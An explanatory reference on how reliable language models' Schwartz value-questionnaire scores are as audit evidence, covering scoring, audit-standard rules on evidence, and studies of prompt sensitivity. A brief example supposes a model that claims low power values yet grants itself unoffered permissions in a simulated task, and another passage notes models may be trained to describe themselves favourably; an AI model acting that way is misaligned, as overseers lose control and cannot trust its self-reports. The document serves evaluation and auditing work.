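# Reliability standards for using language model value questionnaire scores as audit evidence

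## What a value questionnaire measures and what an audit asks of evidence

Psychologists write value questionnaires, fixed sets of statements answered on a rating scale, to measure what a person considers important. Researchers now also give these questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Gemini, and report the scores as a profile of the model. An auditor examining a model for a regulator, a customer or the developer may have to decide how much weight to give such a profile. That depends partly on how steady the scores are and partly on what the auditor wants to conclude from them. Psychologists have studied both problems in people for decades, and financial auditors have written rules on what information can support an opinion.

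### One item, from prompt to score

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), in which respondents read descriptions of people, each a sentence or two long, and rate how similar they are to each person. In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave the 40-item version to Google's Gemini 2.0, OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

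One of the portraits concerns success and impressing other people. The prompt contains an instruction to think about how much the person in the portrait "is or is not like you", followed by the portrait and six answer labels. The model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to those probabilities. With random drawing, the same prompt can lead to a different answer on the next run. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) urge evaluators to account for this variation.

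Gemini replied that it had no personal desire to impress anyone, but that its developers and users do evaluate its performance, which is something like success. It chose "a little like me", which the researcher records as a 3. On the same theme, DeepSeek replied that as an AI it had no goals or ambitions of its own. Segerer reads this as reluctance to pose as an agent that wants to get ahead, rather than as a rejection of achievement. The two replies are about rather different things, but both become ratings of the same value, achievement.

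The six labels are "not at all like me" (1), "not like me" (2), "a little like me" (3), "somewhat like me" (4), "like me" (5) and "very much like me" (6). Four express some degree of likeness and two express none. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that he put more points on the positive side because people used it more in pretests. Gemini's 3 is therefore mild agreement, despite being below the arithmetic middle of the scale. Some versions also number the labels in the opposite direction. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents a 21-item version in which 1 means "very much like me" and 6 means "not like me at all". Anyone who compares scores across studies without checking the direction could mistake strong agreement for strong disagreement.

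### The ten values and the scoring

Each PVQ item belongs to one of ten values. Schwartz defines a value by the goal it expresses, and he arranges the ten in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Neighbouring values form four larger groups.

| Value | Goal | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is often in contact with | Self-transcendence |
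| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that could upset others or break social norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
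| Achievement | Personal success by social standards of competence | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |

The theory behind the circle is about human beings. Schwartz holds that values represent the motives people need to cope with three requirements of survival: the needs of the body, coordination with others, and the welfare of the group. The portrait format also assumes that people who have never put their values into words can still recognise them when they compare themselves with somebody else. A language model has no body to look after, and it is an open question whether it can recognise itself in a portrait in any comparable sense.

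Scoring is simple arithmetic. The raw score for a value is the mean of the ratings on its items. Many researchers then centre the scores, which means subtracting the respondent's own average:

*centred score = mean of the value's items − mean of all 40 items*

The reason is that some respondents rate everything high. Suppose that two models produce the following figures, invented for illustration.

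| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the four benevolence items | 6, 6, 5, 6 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Raw benevolence score | 5.75 | 5.00 |
| Raw power score | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| Mean of all 40 items | 5.50 | 3.80 |
| Centred benevolence score | +0.25 | +1.20 |
| Centred power score | −0.50 | −1.80 |

Model A has the higher raw score for benevolence, but it gives high ratings to nearly every item, including the portraits of people who want to give orders, and its benevolence score is barely above its average rating. Model B's benevolence score is well above its scores for other values. Model B therefore ranks higher on benevolence after centring, which subtracts each model's average rating from its scores.

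Similarly, in Segerer's data, ChatGPT gave the highest average ratings in all four groups of values, including groups that Schwartz's theory treats as opposites. In the regression, which separates the effect of the respondent from the effect of the kind of item, ChatGPT's coefficient was 0.478, so its odds of giving an item a higher rating were about 1.6 times Gemini's. Without some correction, a reader would conclude that ChatGPT cares more about all four groups of values.

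Psychologists disagree about whether the correction is always right. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) report Schwartz's argument for it, which is that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure each value's relative importance. Borg and Bardi answer that a high overall average can also carry information, since people who rate many values as important may be more guided by values than others are. The choice has large effects on results. In a meta-analysis they cite, the correlation between power values and agreeableness, a personality trait, was −.57 with centred ratings and −.25 with raw ones.

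Centred scores show only how a model rates a value relative to its other ratings, because a respondent's centred ratings always add up to zero across the 40 items. They can show that a model rates benevolence above power, but not that it rates either one highly. A test such as "power must score below 3" therefore only makes sense on raw scores, but a habit of agreeing can by itself push a model's raw score past the threshold. The auditor needs both scores, along with the version of the questionnaire and the direction of its scale.

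### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a score remains when things that should not matter change. Validity is how well the score supports the conclusion drawn from it.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) distinguishes three kinds of reliability that apply to language models. Internal consistency is the degree to which items meant to measure the same thing receive similar answers. Test–retest reliability is the stability of the score when the same respondent takes the same questionnaire again. Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between answers to prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. It needs special attention in language models because small changes in wording or layout can change their answers.

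Even with human respondents, the PVQ is only moderately consistent. For the 40-item version, Schwartz reports an average Cronbach's alpha, an index of internal consistency where 1 is perfect, of .64 across the ten values, with single values ranging from .47 to .75. The revised 57-item version reaches .77 on the same ten values. In classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error, the correlation between a score and any other variable cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If the reliability is .64, the correlation can be at most .80, even when the other variable is measured without error.

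Poor reliability limits validity, but good reliability does not guarantee it. Lin describes a model that scores high on items about conscientiousness but shows no corresponding pattern in the accuracy of its work or in simulated deadlines. Suppose this model gave identical answers in a thousand runs and under fifty wordings of the prompt. Its highly reliable score would support the conclusion that the model describes itself as conscientious, but would still give no reason to expect careful work. Because the same score can support one conclusion and not another, psychologists now treat validity as a property of an interpretation of scores, not of the questionnaire.

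A questionnaire's record with people therefore does not transfer to a model. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the revised PVQ on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of its 19 narrower values reliably in the vast majority of the groups. This is impressive evidence about people, but Lin objects that changing the respondent changes what the score could mean, so the questionnaire has to be tested again on models.

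How much validation a score needs depends on what one thinks it refers to. Lin cites a strict view on which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the respondent and changes in it cause changes in the score. By that standard, nobody can validate a model's benevolence score without first showing that there is something in the model for it to measure. Ye and colleagues use a weaker definition, on which a "construct" in a language model is a systematic pattern in its responses, with no claim about an underlying mental state. This seems enough for most audits, since a regulator usually wants to know what a model will do, not whether it truly cares. But it leaves open the hard question of whether the pattern continues outside the questionnaire. Ye and colleagues think studies that only administer a scale and report the scores have limited scientific value.

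### What auditing standards mean by evidence

Financial auditors face a similar problem when a company's managers tell them that the accounts are in order. Two standards govern how they may use such information. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), and national bodies publish their own editions, such as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500, Audit Evidence* (2023). In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has its own standard, *AS 1105*. Both standards are about company accounts, and neither binds auditors of AI models, who have separate frameworks. They are useful here because they explain in more detail than most writing on AI evaluation how a piece of information comes to support a conclusion.

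In both standards, audit evidence is the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind an opinion. It must be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence, and auditors need more when the risk of error is higher and less when the evidence is of better quality. Appropriateness refers to that quality, which the standards divide into relevance and reliability. Relevance is the evidence's bearing on the claim being tested, and is fairly close to what psychologists call validity. Reliability has a broader meaning for auditors than for psychologists because it covers the source of the information and the circumstances in which the auditor obtained it. A score could be identical every time the questionnaire is repeated and still be unreliable in the auditors' sense because the developer produced it and nobody checked it.

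Under AS 1105, more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence". ISA 500 uses the softer "may not compensate". Applied to a questionnaire, the rule means that ten thousand further runs will estimate a model's average answer very precisely but will not show how that answer relates to the model's conduct.

The standards' rules on inquiry, the auditors' word for asking people questions, are even more relevant to self-report, meaning what a model says about itself when asked. Under AS 1105, inquiry of company personnel does not by itself provide enough evidence to conclude that a control works. ISA 500 takes the same position and adds that inquiry may produce evidence of a misstatement but does not ordinarily show, on its own, that there is none. The analogy with a model is loose because the standards concern inquiry of knowledgeable people, and a model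 may not be a knowledgeable source about itself. If anything, this is a reason for more caution. An auditor can investigate further if a model strongly endorses the portrait of a man who wants others to do as he says, but a spotless profile provides little reassurance.

The auditor's checks also depend on who ran the questionnaire. When the information comes from the company under audit, both standards require the auditor to check that it is accurate, complete, and precise enough for the purpose. For a developer's questionnaire score, accuracy would mean that the reported numbers match the model's actual replies. Completeness would mean that the developer handed over every run, including refusals and answers that fitted none of the six labels. Precision would mean ratings for each item instead of a single summary figure. If an outside laboratory produced the score and the developer passed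 it on electronically, a newer paragraph of AS 1105 requires the auditor to find out where the information came from and whether the developer altered it. According to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025), that paragraph applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

Evidence from different sources is sometimes inconsistent. For example, a model might score very low on power in the questionnaire and then, in a simulated office task, give itself permissions that nobody offered. ISA 500 requires the auditor to determine what changes or additions to the procedures would resolve the inconsistency, and to consider its effect on the rest of the audit. AS 1105 likewise requires the auditor to perform the procedures necessary to resolve it. The same duty applies when the auditor doubts the reliability of a single source. Neither standard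 specifies in advance which source should prevail or lets the auditor settle on a compromise between them. In the example, the auditor would have to test the model's conduct further and then review every other finding that relied on the model's self-reports.

IAASB (2026) published a draft revision of ISA 500 in August, with comments due by 15 December 2026. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text. According to a summary by the Australian standard-setter, AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the main change is that auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, whereas they now need only consider them. The draft also names accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as five attributes of reliability. Absence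 of bias would be the difficult one for a questionnaire to satisfy if developers train their models to describe themselves favourably.

### Three conclusions from one score

An auditor can use the same score to support a record claim, a comparison claim or a behaviour claim. This division is this reference's own and appears in neither auditing standard. Lin orders research claims on a similar principle, requiring more evidence for more ambitious claims.

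A record claim is only about what a model answered under stated conditions. An example is "Gemini 2.0 chose 'a little like me' for the portrait about success and impressing others." To support it, the auditor needs the full prompt, the model version, the settings, the date, the complete reply and the rule that turned the reply into a number. The answer does not have to be stable, because the claim does not cover later runs. An auditor can use record claims to show, for instance, that a developer's published profile matches its logs.

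A comparison claim places a model above or below another model, another version or a fixed cut-off. Segerer, for example, concludes that DeepSeek rates self-enhancement items lower than the two Western models do. To rely on such a claim, an auditor needs a sound record for each model, as well as evidence that the difference is larger than the variation from new runs or equivalent wordings and that the models used the scale in the same way. Segerer estimates DeepSeek's additional reduction on these items at −2.08 in log-odds, with a 95% interval from −5.28 to −0.096. DeepSeek's odds of giving a higher rating are therefore about an eighth of what its general rating level would predict, but the interval runs from a drop of more than 99% to one of about 9%. Segerer describes no repeat runs or alternative wordings, so the interval cannot include the variation from either. If DeepSeek's low ratings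 come from declining to talk about itself as an agent, the numerical difference could be real without being a difference in values.

A behaviour claim is a claim about how a model will act in use, for example that DeepSeek R1 will be less inclined than Gemini 2.0 to take control of decisions that belong to its users. The requirements for a comparison still apply, because a model whose power score moves by a whole point when someone reorders the answer labels has no single score to compare with its behaviour. The auditor also needs evidence that scores on this questionnaire correlate with behaviour, in this kind of model and in the setting where people will use it. That evidence has to come from watching what models do or examining how they work inside. More questionnaire data cannot provide it, for the reason AS 1105 gives about evidence of the same type. An auditor who already has good tests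 of the behaviour can base the claim on those instead of the questionnaire.

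## Why the same model gets different scores

To claim that one model scores above another, an auditor has to know how much each model's score would change if someone gave the questionnaire again slightly differently. At least eight things can change the score. The examples below illustrate them with the PVQ portrait about success.

| Source of variation | Example |
|---|---|
| Option order | "Very much like me" comes first instead of last |
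| Option labels | The options carry the letters A to F instead of the numbers 1 to 6 |
| Task instruction | The prompt asks for a rating of similarity instead of asking how much the person is like the model |
| Item wording | The person in the portrait wants to make an impression on others instead of wanting to impress them |
| Item order | The portrait comes after one about wealth instead of one about helping others |
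| Earlier conversation | The user asks for a joke before giving the questionnaire |
| Random sampling | The prompt stays the same, but the software draws different tokens |
| Reading of the answer | The researcher takes the model's probabilities for the six options instead of its written reply |

When the new prompt means the same as the old one, any change it causes in the answer is a prompt artifact.

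### Option order and option labels

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Each model answered every question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of eleven altered forms, for a total of 167,400 answers. When the options were reversed, all nine models became more likely to choose whichever answer now came last. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. People also tend to favor later options when an interviewer reads them aloud.

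On a PVQ that lists "very much like me" last, this tendency would raise every raw score. Centring would remove an increase that was equal on all 40 items, but the increase is probably larger on items where the model has no clear answer. It is also uncertain what the models favour. In one of the paper's examples, the numbers stay in place while the wording moves, so a model that favours the number 5 would produce the same result as one that favours the last line.

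Other models favour the opposite end of the list. *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on 1,235 opinion questions. The tests used five rewordings of each answer scale, six orders of the options and four ways of labelling them. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, favoured the first option and sometimes switched from one side of the scale to the other on the same question. Instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests, cut the variance of the answers by about half. An auditor therefore cannot correct a score by assuming that all models favour the same end of a list.

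When Kandlinger and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the instruction-tuned models were more consistent without explicit labels than with them. The researchers explain this as a conflict between a symbol and its meaning, as when "1" stands for strong agreement in one prompt and strong disagreement in the next. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) also reports large shifts in survey answers after changes to the direction of the options and the form of the reply. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) had already compared rising and falling scales.

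The number of answer options can also change a model's scores. Rupprecht and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested reproduced their original answers less often on longer scales, and that the larger models' answers moved towards the centre when the scale had a middle option. The PVQ has six options and no midpoint, so a researcher who adds "neutral" is using a different questionnaire, and its scores are not comparable with the original's.

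### Four parts of the prompt in one experiment

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured both how much models' answers move and what the questionnaire should detect, to see whether the movement is large by comparison. They gave 13 open-weight models two personality tests with five-point scales, the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. The models had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), a rough measure of size.

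Each prompt told the model to be one of five fictional people. The researchers wrote or collected five versions each of the person's description, the task instruction, the item and the option symbols. The symbols were Arabic numerals, Roman numerals, capital letters, small letters, and x1 to x5. Combining these versions gave 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 prompts for each person and item, all supposed to mean the same thing.

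For every prompt, the researchers recorded the probability of each of the five answers. They compared these distributions using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total movement of probability that turns one distribution into the other, with each portion multiplied by the number of scale steps it moves. If a model puts all its probability on 4 under one prompt and splits it evenly between 3 and 4 under another, half of the probability moves one step, so the distance is 0.5. The distance can be large even when the average rating stays the same. If a model shifts from putting all its probability on 3 to splitting it evenly between 2 and 4, the distance is 1, but the average is still 3.

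On the Big Five Inventory, the average distance between a model's answers to two equivalent prompts ranged from 0.50 steps for Ministral-3-3B to 1.05 for Qwen3-0.6B. Most models were less consistent on the Short Dark Triad. Larger models were more consistent in some families but not in others. The distance fell from 0.82 to 0.58 between the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models but rose from 0.50 to 0.59 between the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter Ministral models. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the item or changing the person. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and Llama models to the symbols.

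The researchers then asked how much of the variation came from each component. For a component *k*, they calculated

*R²ₖ = (SS_T − SS_W(k)) / SS_T*

where *SS_T* is the total variation among all 3,125 combinations of person and prompt for one item, based on squared distances, and *SS_W(k)* is the variation that remains among prompts sharing the same version of *k*. If the instruction were the only thing that mattered, all prompts with the same instruction would give the same distribution, nothing would remain, and its *R²* would be 1.

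The artifact share of explained variation (ASV) compares the four components that should not matter with the one that should:

*ASV = (sum of R² for the four artifact components) / (the same sum + R² for the person)*

In an invented example, the figures are 0.20 for the instruction, 0.15 for the symbols, 0.04 for the item wording, 0.01 for the wording of the person and 0.20 for the person's identity. The first four add up to 0.40 and all five to 0.60, so the ASV is 0.40 / 0.60, or 67%. In the experiment, the ASV was above 50% for most models and most items. It was lower in the larger models, but some items stayed above 50% even at 14 billion parameters. Schwager and colleagues conclude that none of the models was robust enough for the tests they gave it.

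The 50% mark is less serious than it sounds, because the artifact share combines four components while the target is a single component. If each artifact component explained half as much as the person did, the ASV would be 67%. The fictional people may also have been described in too little detail. One of them, Antonia Crockett, is 28 and likes street photography, yoga and late-night coding, which gives a model little basis for deciding whether she "starts quarrels with others". Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that weak descriptions could have inflated the artifact share.

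The prompts were not perfectly equivalent either. One instruction tells the model to answer in a way that matches its description, and another includes an example about liking to spend time with others, which is close to a test item itself. One version of Antonia's description turns her habit of putting off financial reviews into a financial struggle, which might reasonably lead a human actor to answer the items about worry differently. But these differences cannot explain the whole result. Rewording the person's description had one of the smallest effects in most cases, while changing the option symbols, which have no content, had one of the largest.

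It is less clear how far the result applies to a value audit. The questionnaires measured personality, the models were small, and the researchers did not reverse the answer options. An auditor will also usually question a model without giving it a persona, so there is no persona effect to compare with the artifacts. For a claim that compares two models, the natural substitute is the difference between them, which Schwager and colleagues' figures do not give.

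Some evidence also suggests that instructions matter less in other tasks. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), models had to infer a person's answers from their earlier ones. Several instructions to be consistent gave similar results, while an instruction to be inconsistent changed them. Those models could draw a good deal of information from the earlier answers. A model rating a portrait of itself has much less information to use, so the instruction may influence it more.

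### Item wording and item order

In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) gave the same two personality tests to larger models. Their main experiments covered 23 open-weight models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and they added six more for a test of reasoning. They put the questions in 250 random orders and wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. In the main experiments, they set the temperature to zero so that the software would always pick the most likely token.

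Paraphrasing added to the variation from reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not reliably in the 19 smaller ones. This is a little surprising, since larger models are usually steadier. Perhaps they respond to differences in wording that don't affect small models. Schwager and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the Qwen family, where only the 14-billion-parameter model was unusually sensitive to item wording. However, there were only four large models, and the correlation between size and the effect of paraphrasing fell just short of statistical significance.

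In the nine models Rupprecht and colleagues tested, paraphrasing a whole question usually made answers less consistent than replacing five of its words with synonyms did. Combining a paraphrase with reversed answer options reduced consistency the most in eight of the nine. A developer who tests one change at a time may therefore overstate how consistent a model's answers will be when several things change at once.

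Item order matters only if the earlier items and answers stay in the conversation, as they did in Tosato and colleagues' reordering test. Even in models above 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the answers to a single question was over 0.3 on the five-point scale. This variation is noticeable but modest, since an item that gets a 4 in nine runs out of ten and a 5 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3. A score that averages several items will usually vary less. The evidence at this size is limited because the only model above 400 billion parameters in the main experiments was Llama 3.1 405B.

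Larger models were more consistent overall, but they also gave more extreme answers, with higher ratings for agreeableness and lower ones for the dark traits. Tosato and colleagues point out that scores near the end of a scale have less room to vary. Similarly, a model that rates every benevolence item 6, the highest rating, could have a very steady score partly because the score can't go any higher.

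Answers varied about as much after the researchers rewrote the items to avoid asking software about human feelings, changing "Is depressed, blue", for example, to "Focuses on negative aspects". The references to human feelings therefore don't seem to explain the variation.

### Earlier conversation

A researcher can remove the effect of item order by asking each question in a new conversation. Tosato and colleagues used paraphrased questions to compare this method with asking all the questions in one conversation. Using one conversation made answers much more variable for models below 50 billion parameters but less variable for the four larger models. The larger models may be steadier because they can match their earlier answers. If so, part of their consistency comes from the conversation and could disappear when a user asks a single question.

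*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) also tested whether talking to a model about something else first, as users do, changes its answers to the 40-item PVQ. Each of 21 models held short conversations with a second copy of itself, which played a human user. The topics were grammar, a joke, a poem, history and chess. The next message was a single PVQ item with its answers in random order. The study repeated this for all 40 items, starting from the same point in the conversation each time.

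Kovač and colleagues measured ipsative stability in models that were not playing a character. This is the correlation between the order of a model's ten values after one topic and their order after another, so a model whose values keep the same order scores 1. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct scored 0.84 and Qwen-72B 0.73, but the chat version of Llama-2-70B scored 0.47 and its base version 0.17. For comparison, two studies of people found correlations of 0.66 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.59 between 20 and 28. Kovač and colleagues warn that this comparison favors the models, because years of growing up should change a person more than a conversation about chess changes a model.

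Ipsative stability also ignores the level of the scores. If every rating dropped by a point after a conversation about history, the order of the values would be the same and the correlation would still be 1. That drop would matter to an auditor checking a raw power score against a fixed limit.

Models that played characters did worse. The researchers tested whether the characters kept their order on each value. For example, a character that valued tradition more than another after a joke should still do so after a poem. For Mixtral, the steadiest model, the correlation between these rankings fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, as the characters' value profiles became more alike. All 21 models are now old, so their results are weak evidence about current products. The method is still useful, particularly when a company gives its chatbot a character and customers have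 long conversations with it.

### Random sampling and reasoning

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations repeatedly rated responsibility and fault in the same stories about healthcare. The median configuration gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of runs, depending on the question. This is far above chance, but on the least consistent question it gave a different answer in more than a third of runs.

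Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this variation but also hides useful information. Suppose a model gives a probability of 45% to a rating of 4, 40% to a rating of 3 and 15% to a rating of 2. At temperature zero it answers 4 every time, while the average over many random draws would be 3.3. If a tiny change in the prompt swapped the first two probabilities, the temperature-zero answer would drop from 4 to 3, but the average would drop only from 3.3 to 3.25.

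Tosato and colleagues found that reasoning in writing before answering made most of the models they compared less consistent across runs, with the temperature at 0.6 and the questions in random order. The models wrote different justifications in different runs and then reached different answers. Most of them also became more certain of the tokens they produced. High confidence in a single answer is therefore poor evidence that the next run will produce the same one.

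Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, nevertheless recommends written reasoning, together with dozens of random samples. He compared models' answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in five countries, and found that the use of reasoning and the method of choosing tokens significantly changed how similar the answers appeared. His advice is compatible with Tosato and colleagues' result, provided that researchers take dozens of samples rather than rely on a single answer after reasoning.

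### Reading the answer

Some researchers read a rating from the probabilities a model assigns to the first token of its answer, while others let the model write a response and extract the rating from the text. The two methods can give different scores because a model may assign a high probability to "4" as the first token, yet begin its response with a sentence that leads to "3".

With the first method, models also assign some probability to responses that are not among the options. Schwager and colleagues discarded this probability, which was usually 10% to 15% but over 30% for the two larger Ministral models, and scaled up the rest to 100%. The discarded probability does not seem to explain their main result, since the two largest Qwen models had almost none and were still unstable. They leave open whether artifacts would also dominate written answers.

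Scoring written answers is difficult because models sometimes refuse to answer. In Rupprecht and colleagues' study, 96% of replies on average contained a valid answer, but Qwen2.5-7B gave no usable rating in 91.3% of cases on questions about elections. A score that leaves out such replies covers only the questions the model answered.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make a more general objection in *Flaw or Artifact?*. According to Schwager and colleagues, they argue that the field exaggerates how sensitive models are by relying too heavily on exact matches and token probabilities. Some of Rupprecht and colleagues' results are open to this criticism because the researchers counted a model as fully robust on a question only if its 25 answers had exactly the same distribution before and after the prompt changed. By that standard, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-1.5-Pro were often robust on more than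 half of the questions, and Llama-3.2-1B on fewer than 5%. But a model that picks one of two answers with 80% probability would match its own earlier counts only about one time in seven, even with the same prompt. The smaller models also gave more random answers, so they would have failed this test more often even without a prompt change.

The criticism applies less to the results with reversed options, because those changes were large and in the same direction for all nine models. It also applies less to the Wasserstein distance, which is small when the change is small, although Schwager and colleagues did rely on token probabilities.

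### Evidence that models are consistent

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. The study used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, written with the help of GPT-4, and measured how much a model's answers differed across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended forms. On paraphrases and related questions, models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the human participants, or more so. Llama 3's average inconsistency score across related questions was 0.19, compared with 0.29 for people, on a measure where a complete reversal between two answers scores about 0.46.

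The large models also did not favour options in a particular position, whereas most of the smaller ones did. Size may explain part of the disagreement with Schwager and colleagues, who tested no model above 14 billion parameters. The questions also differed. Most asked whether the model supported or opposed something, and it is easier to stay on one side of an issue than to choose the same point on a six-point scale each time. The models were much less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia, which an auditor may care about most, than on uncontroversial ones.

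Moore and colleagues found base models more consistent than instruction-tuned ones, while Kandlinger and colleagues found the reverse. One study varied the questions and the other varied the answer scales. A base model could also look consistent because it spreads its probability across the answers in much the same way whatever the question is. Schwager and colleagues warn about a similar problem. One of their smallest models hardly reacted to some changes in the prompt, and they think it failed to process that part.

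In a separate test, Moore and colleagues added the names of Schwartz's values to prompts containing the 21-item PVQ. Names of unrelated values influenced the answers more than the name of the relevant value, which should have had the most influence. This casts doubt on the questionnaire even for models that answer paraphrased questions consistently.

### Tests on frontier models

Most of this evidence comes from open-weight models, because researchers can run them cheaply and see their token probabilities. Researchers have run fewer tests on frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time. The most recent large study, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026), gave seven questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, five times each in English and Chinese. It did not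 use the PVQ.

Repeated runs agreed well. A classifier correctly identified which of the nine models had produced a set of ratings 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. A second version of the instructions kept most of each model's profile but changed some scores, with little effect on GPT-5.4 and more on several others. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the closest of the seven to a value questionnaire, was the most sensitive to this change. The researchers used the first instructions in April and the second in June, so model updates could account for some of the difference. Changing the language also changed scores. For example, Chinese prompts produced higher ratings for loyalty and authority.

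The runs agreed well, but Shao and colleagues always used the same item order and asked each item in a separate conversation, so their repeated runs leave out several of the sources of variation in the table at the start. They also asked up to five times when a model refused or gave an unusable reply, and kept the first valid rating. Even so, DeepSeek-V3.2 left 37.8% of items unanswered and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite left 1.9%, so comparing the two models would partly mean comparing different sets of items.

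The following table shows the newest proprietary models in the studies by Rupprecht, Schwager, Kandlinger, Tosato, Kovač, Moore, Shao and their colleagues.

| Source of variation | Newest proprietary models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | No position bias in Moore and colleagues' larger models; a pull towards the last option in Rupprecht and colleagues' |
| Option labels | None | Schwager and colleagues and Kandlinger and colleagues used open-weight models |
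| Task instruction | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Selective changes, mixed up with the date of testing |
| Item wording | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Fairly consistent in one study, sensitive to paraphrasing in the other |
| Item order | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 | Tosato and colleagues did not separate it from random sampling |
| Earlier conversation | GPT-3.5 | More stable than Llama 2, in Kovač and colleagues' tests |
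| Random sampling | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | High agreement over five runs in Shao and colleagues' study |
| Reading of the answer | GPT-4o | Models generally somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers |

Developers have since replaced all of these models with newer ones. The table doesn't show how steady a current frontier model is on the PVQ, though it would be reasonable to expect it to be steadier than a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The auditor, or whoever supplies the score, has to measure its steadiness by varying the prompts.

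## Averaging over option orders and prompts

Any single prompt can shift an answer up or down, so researchers often ask the same item in several ways and average the results. In permutation averaging, they change the order of the options or items between runs. In a multi-prompt ensemble, they use differently worded prompts with the same meaning and report the scores together. An auditor can combine the two methods.

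### The procedure

1. Before the first run, write down every prompt that will count: the instructions, item wordings, option labels and option orders, and the method for drawing item orders.
2. Decide whether to run every combination of these or only a sample.
3. Give the model each item under each chosen combination, several times if the software draws tokens at random.
4. Apply a rule, also written in advance, to refusals and to replies that match none of the options.
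5. Average the valid ratings in stages, starting with repeated runs of the same prompt, then the prompts within each option order, then the option orders, and finally the items that belong to a value.
6. Keep every reply in full, including pilot runs and replies that gave no rating.

If a component stays fixed in step 1, the average applies only to the version used. For example, a developer who varies the instruction but always asks in English has an average for English only. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested models with the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places respondents on two political axes. The positions of all seven models with more than a billion parameters changed significantly with the language, the instruction, the option order and the wording of the persona.

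The stages in step 5 matter when a model refuses more often under some prompts than others. Suppose a model gives a 6 in all ten runs with one option order. With the other order, it gives a 4 in five runs and refuses in the remaining five. Pooling the fifteen ratings gives 5.33, because the first order counts twice as much as the second. Averaging each order separately and then averaging the two results gives 5.

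There seems to be no agreed rule for refusals. Replacing them with the middle of the scale is a poor choice because it makes a model that refuses look like one with moderate values. Asking again until the model gives a number hides how often it refused. A better rule is to leave refusals out of the average, report how many there were for each value, and calculate the score twice more, counting every refusal first as a 1 and then as a 6. If 90 of 100 replies average 5.2 and the other ten are refusals, the score lies between 4.78 and 5.28. For a model that leaves 37.8% of items unanswered, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did in Shao and colleagues' tests, the range on a six-point scale would be almost 1.9 points wide. When a reply is merely in the wrong format, the researcher can reasonably ask again, provided that the log records it.

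### Option orders and item orders

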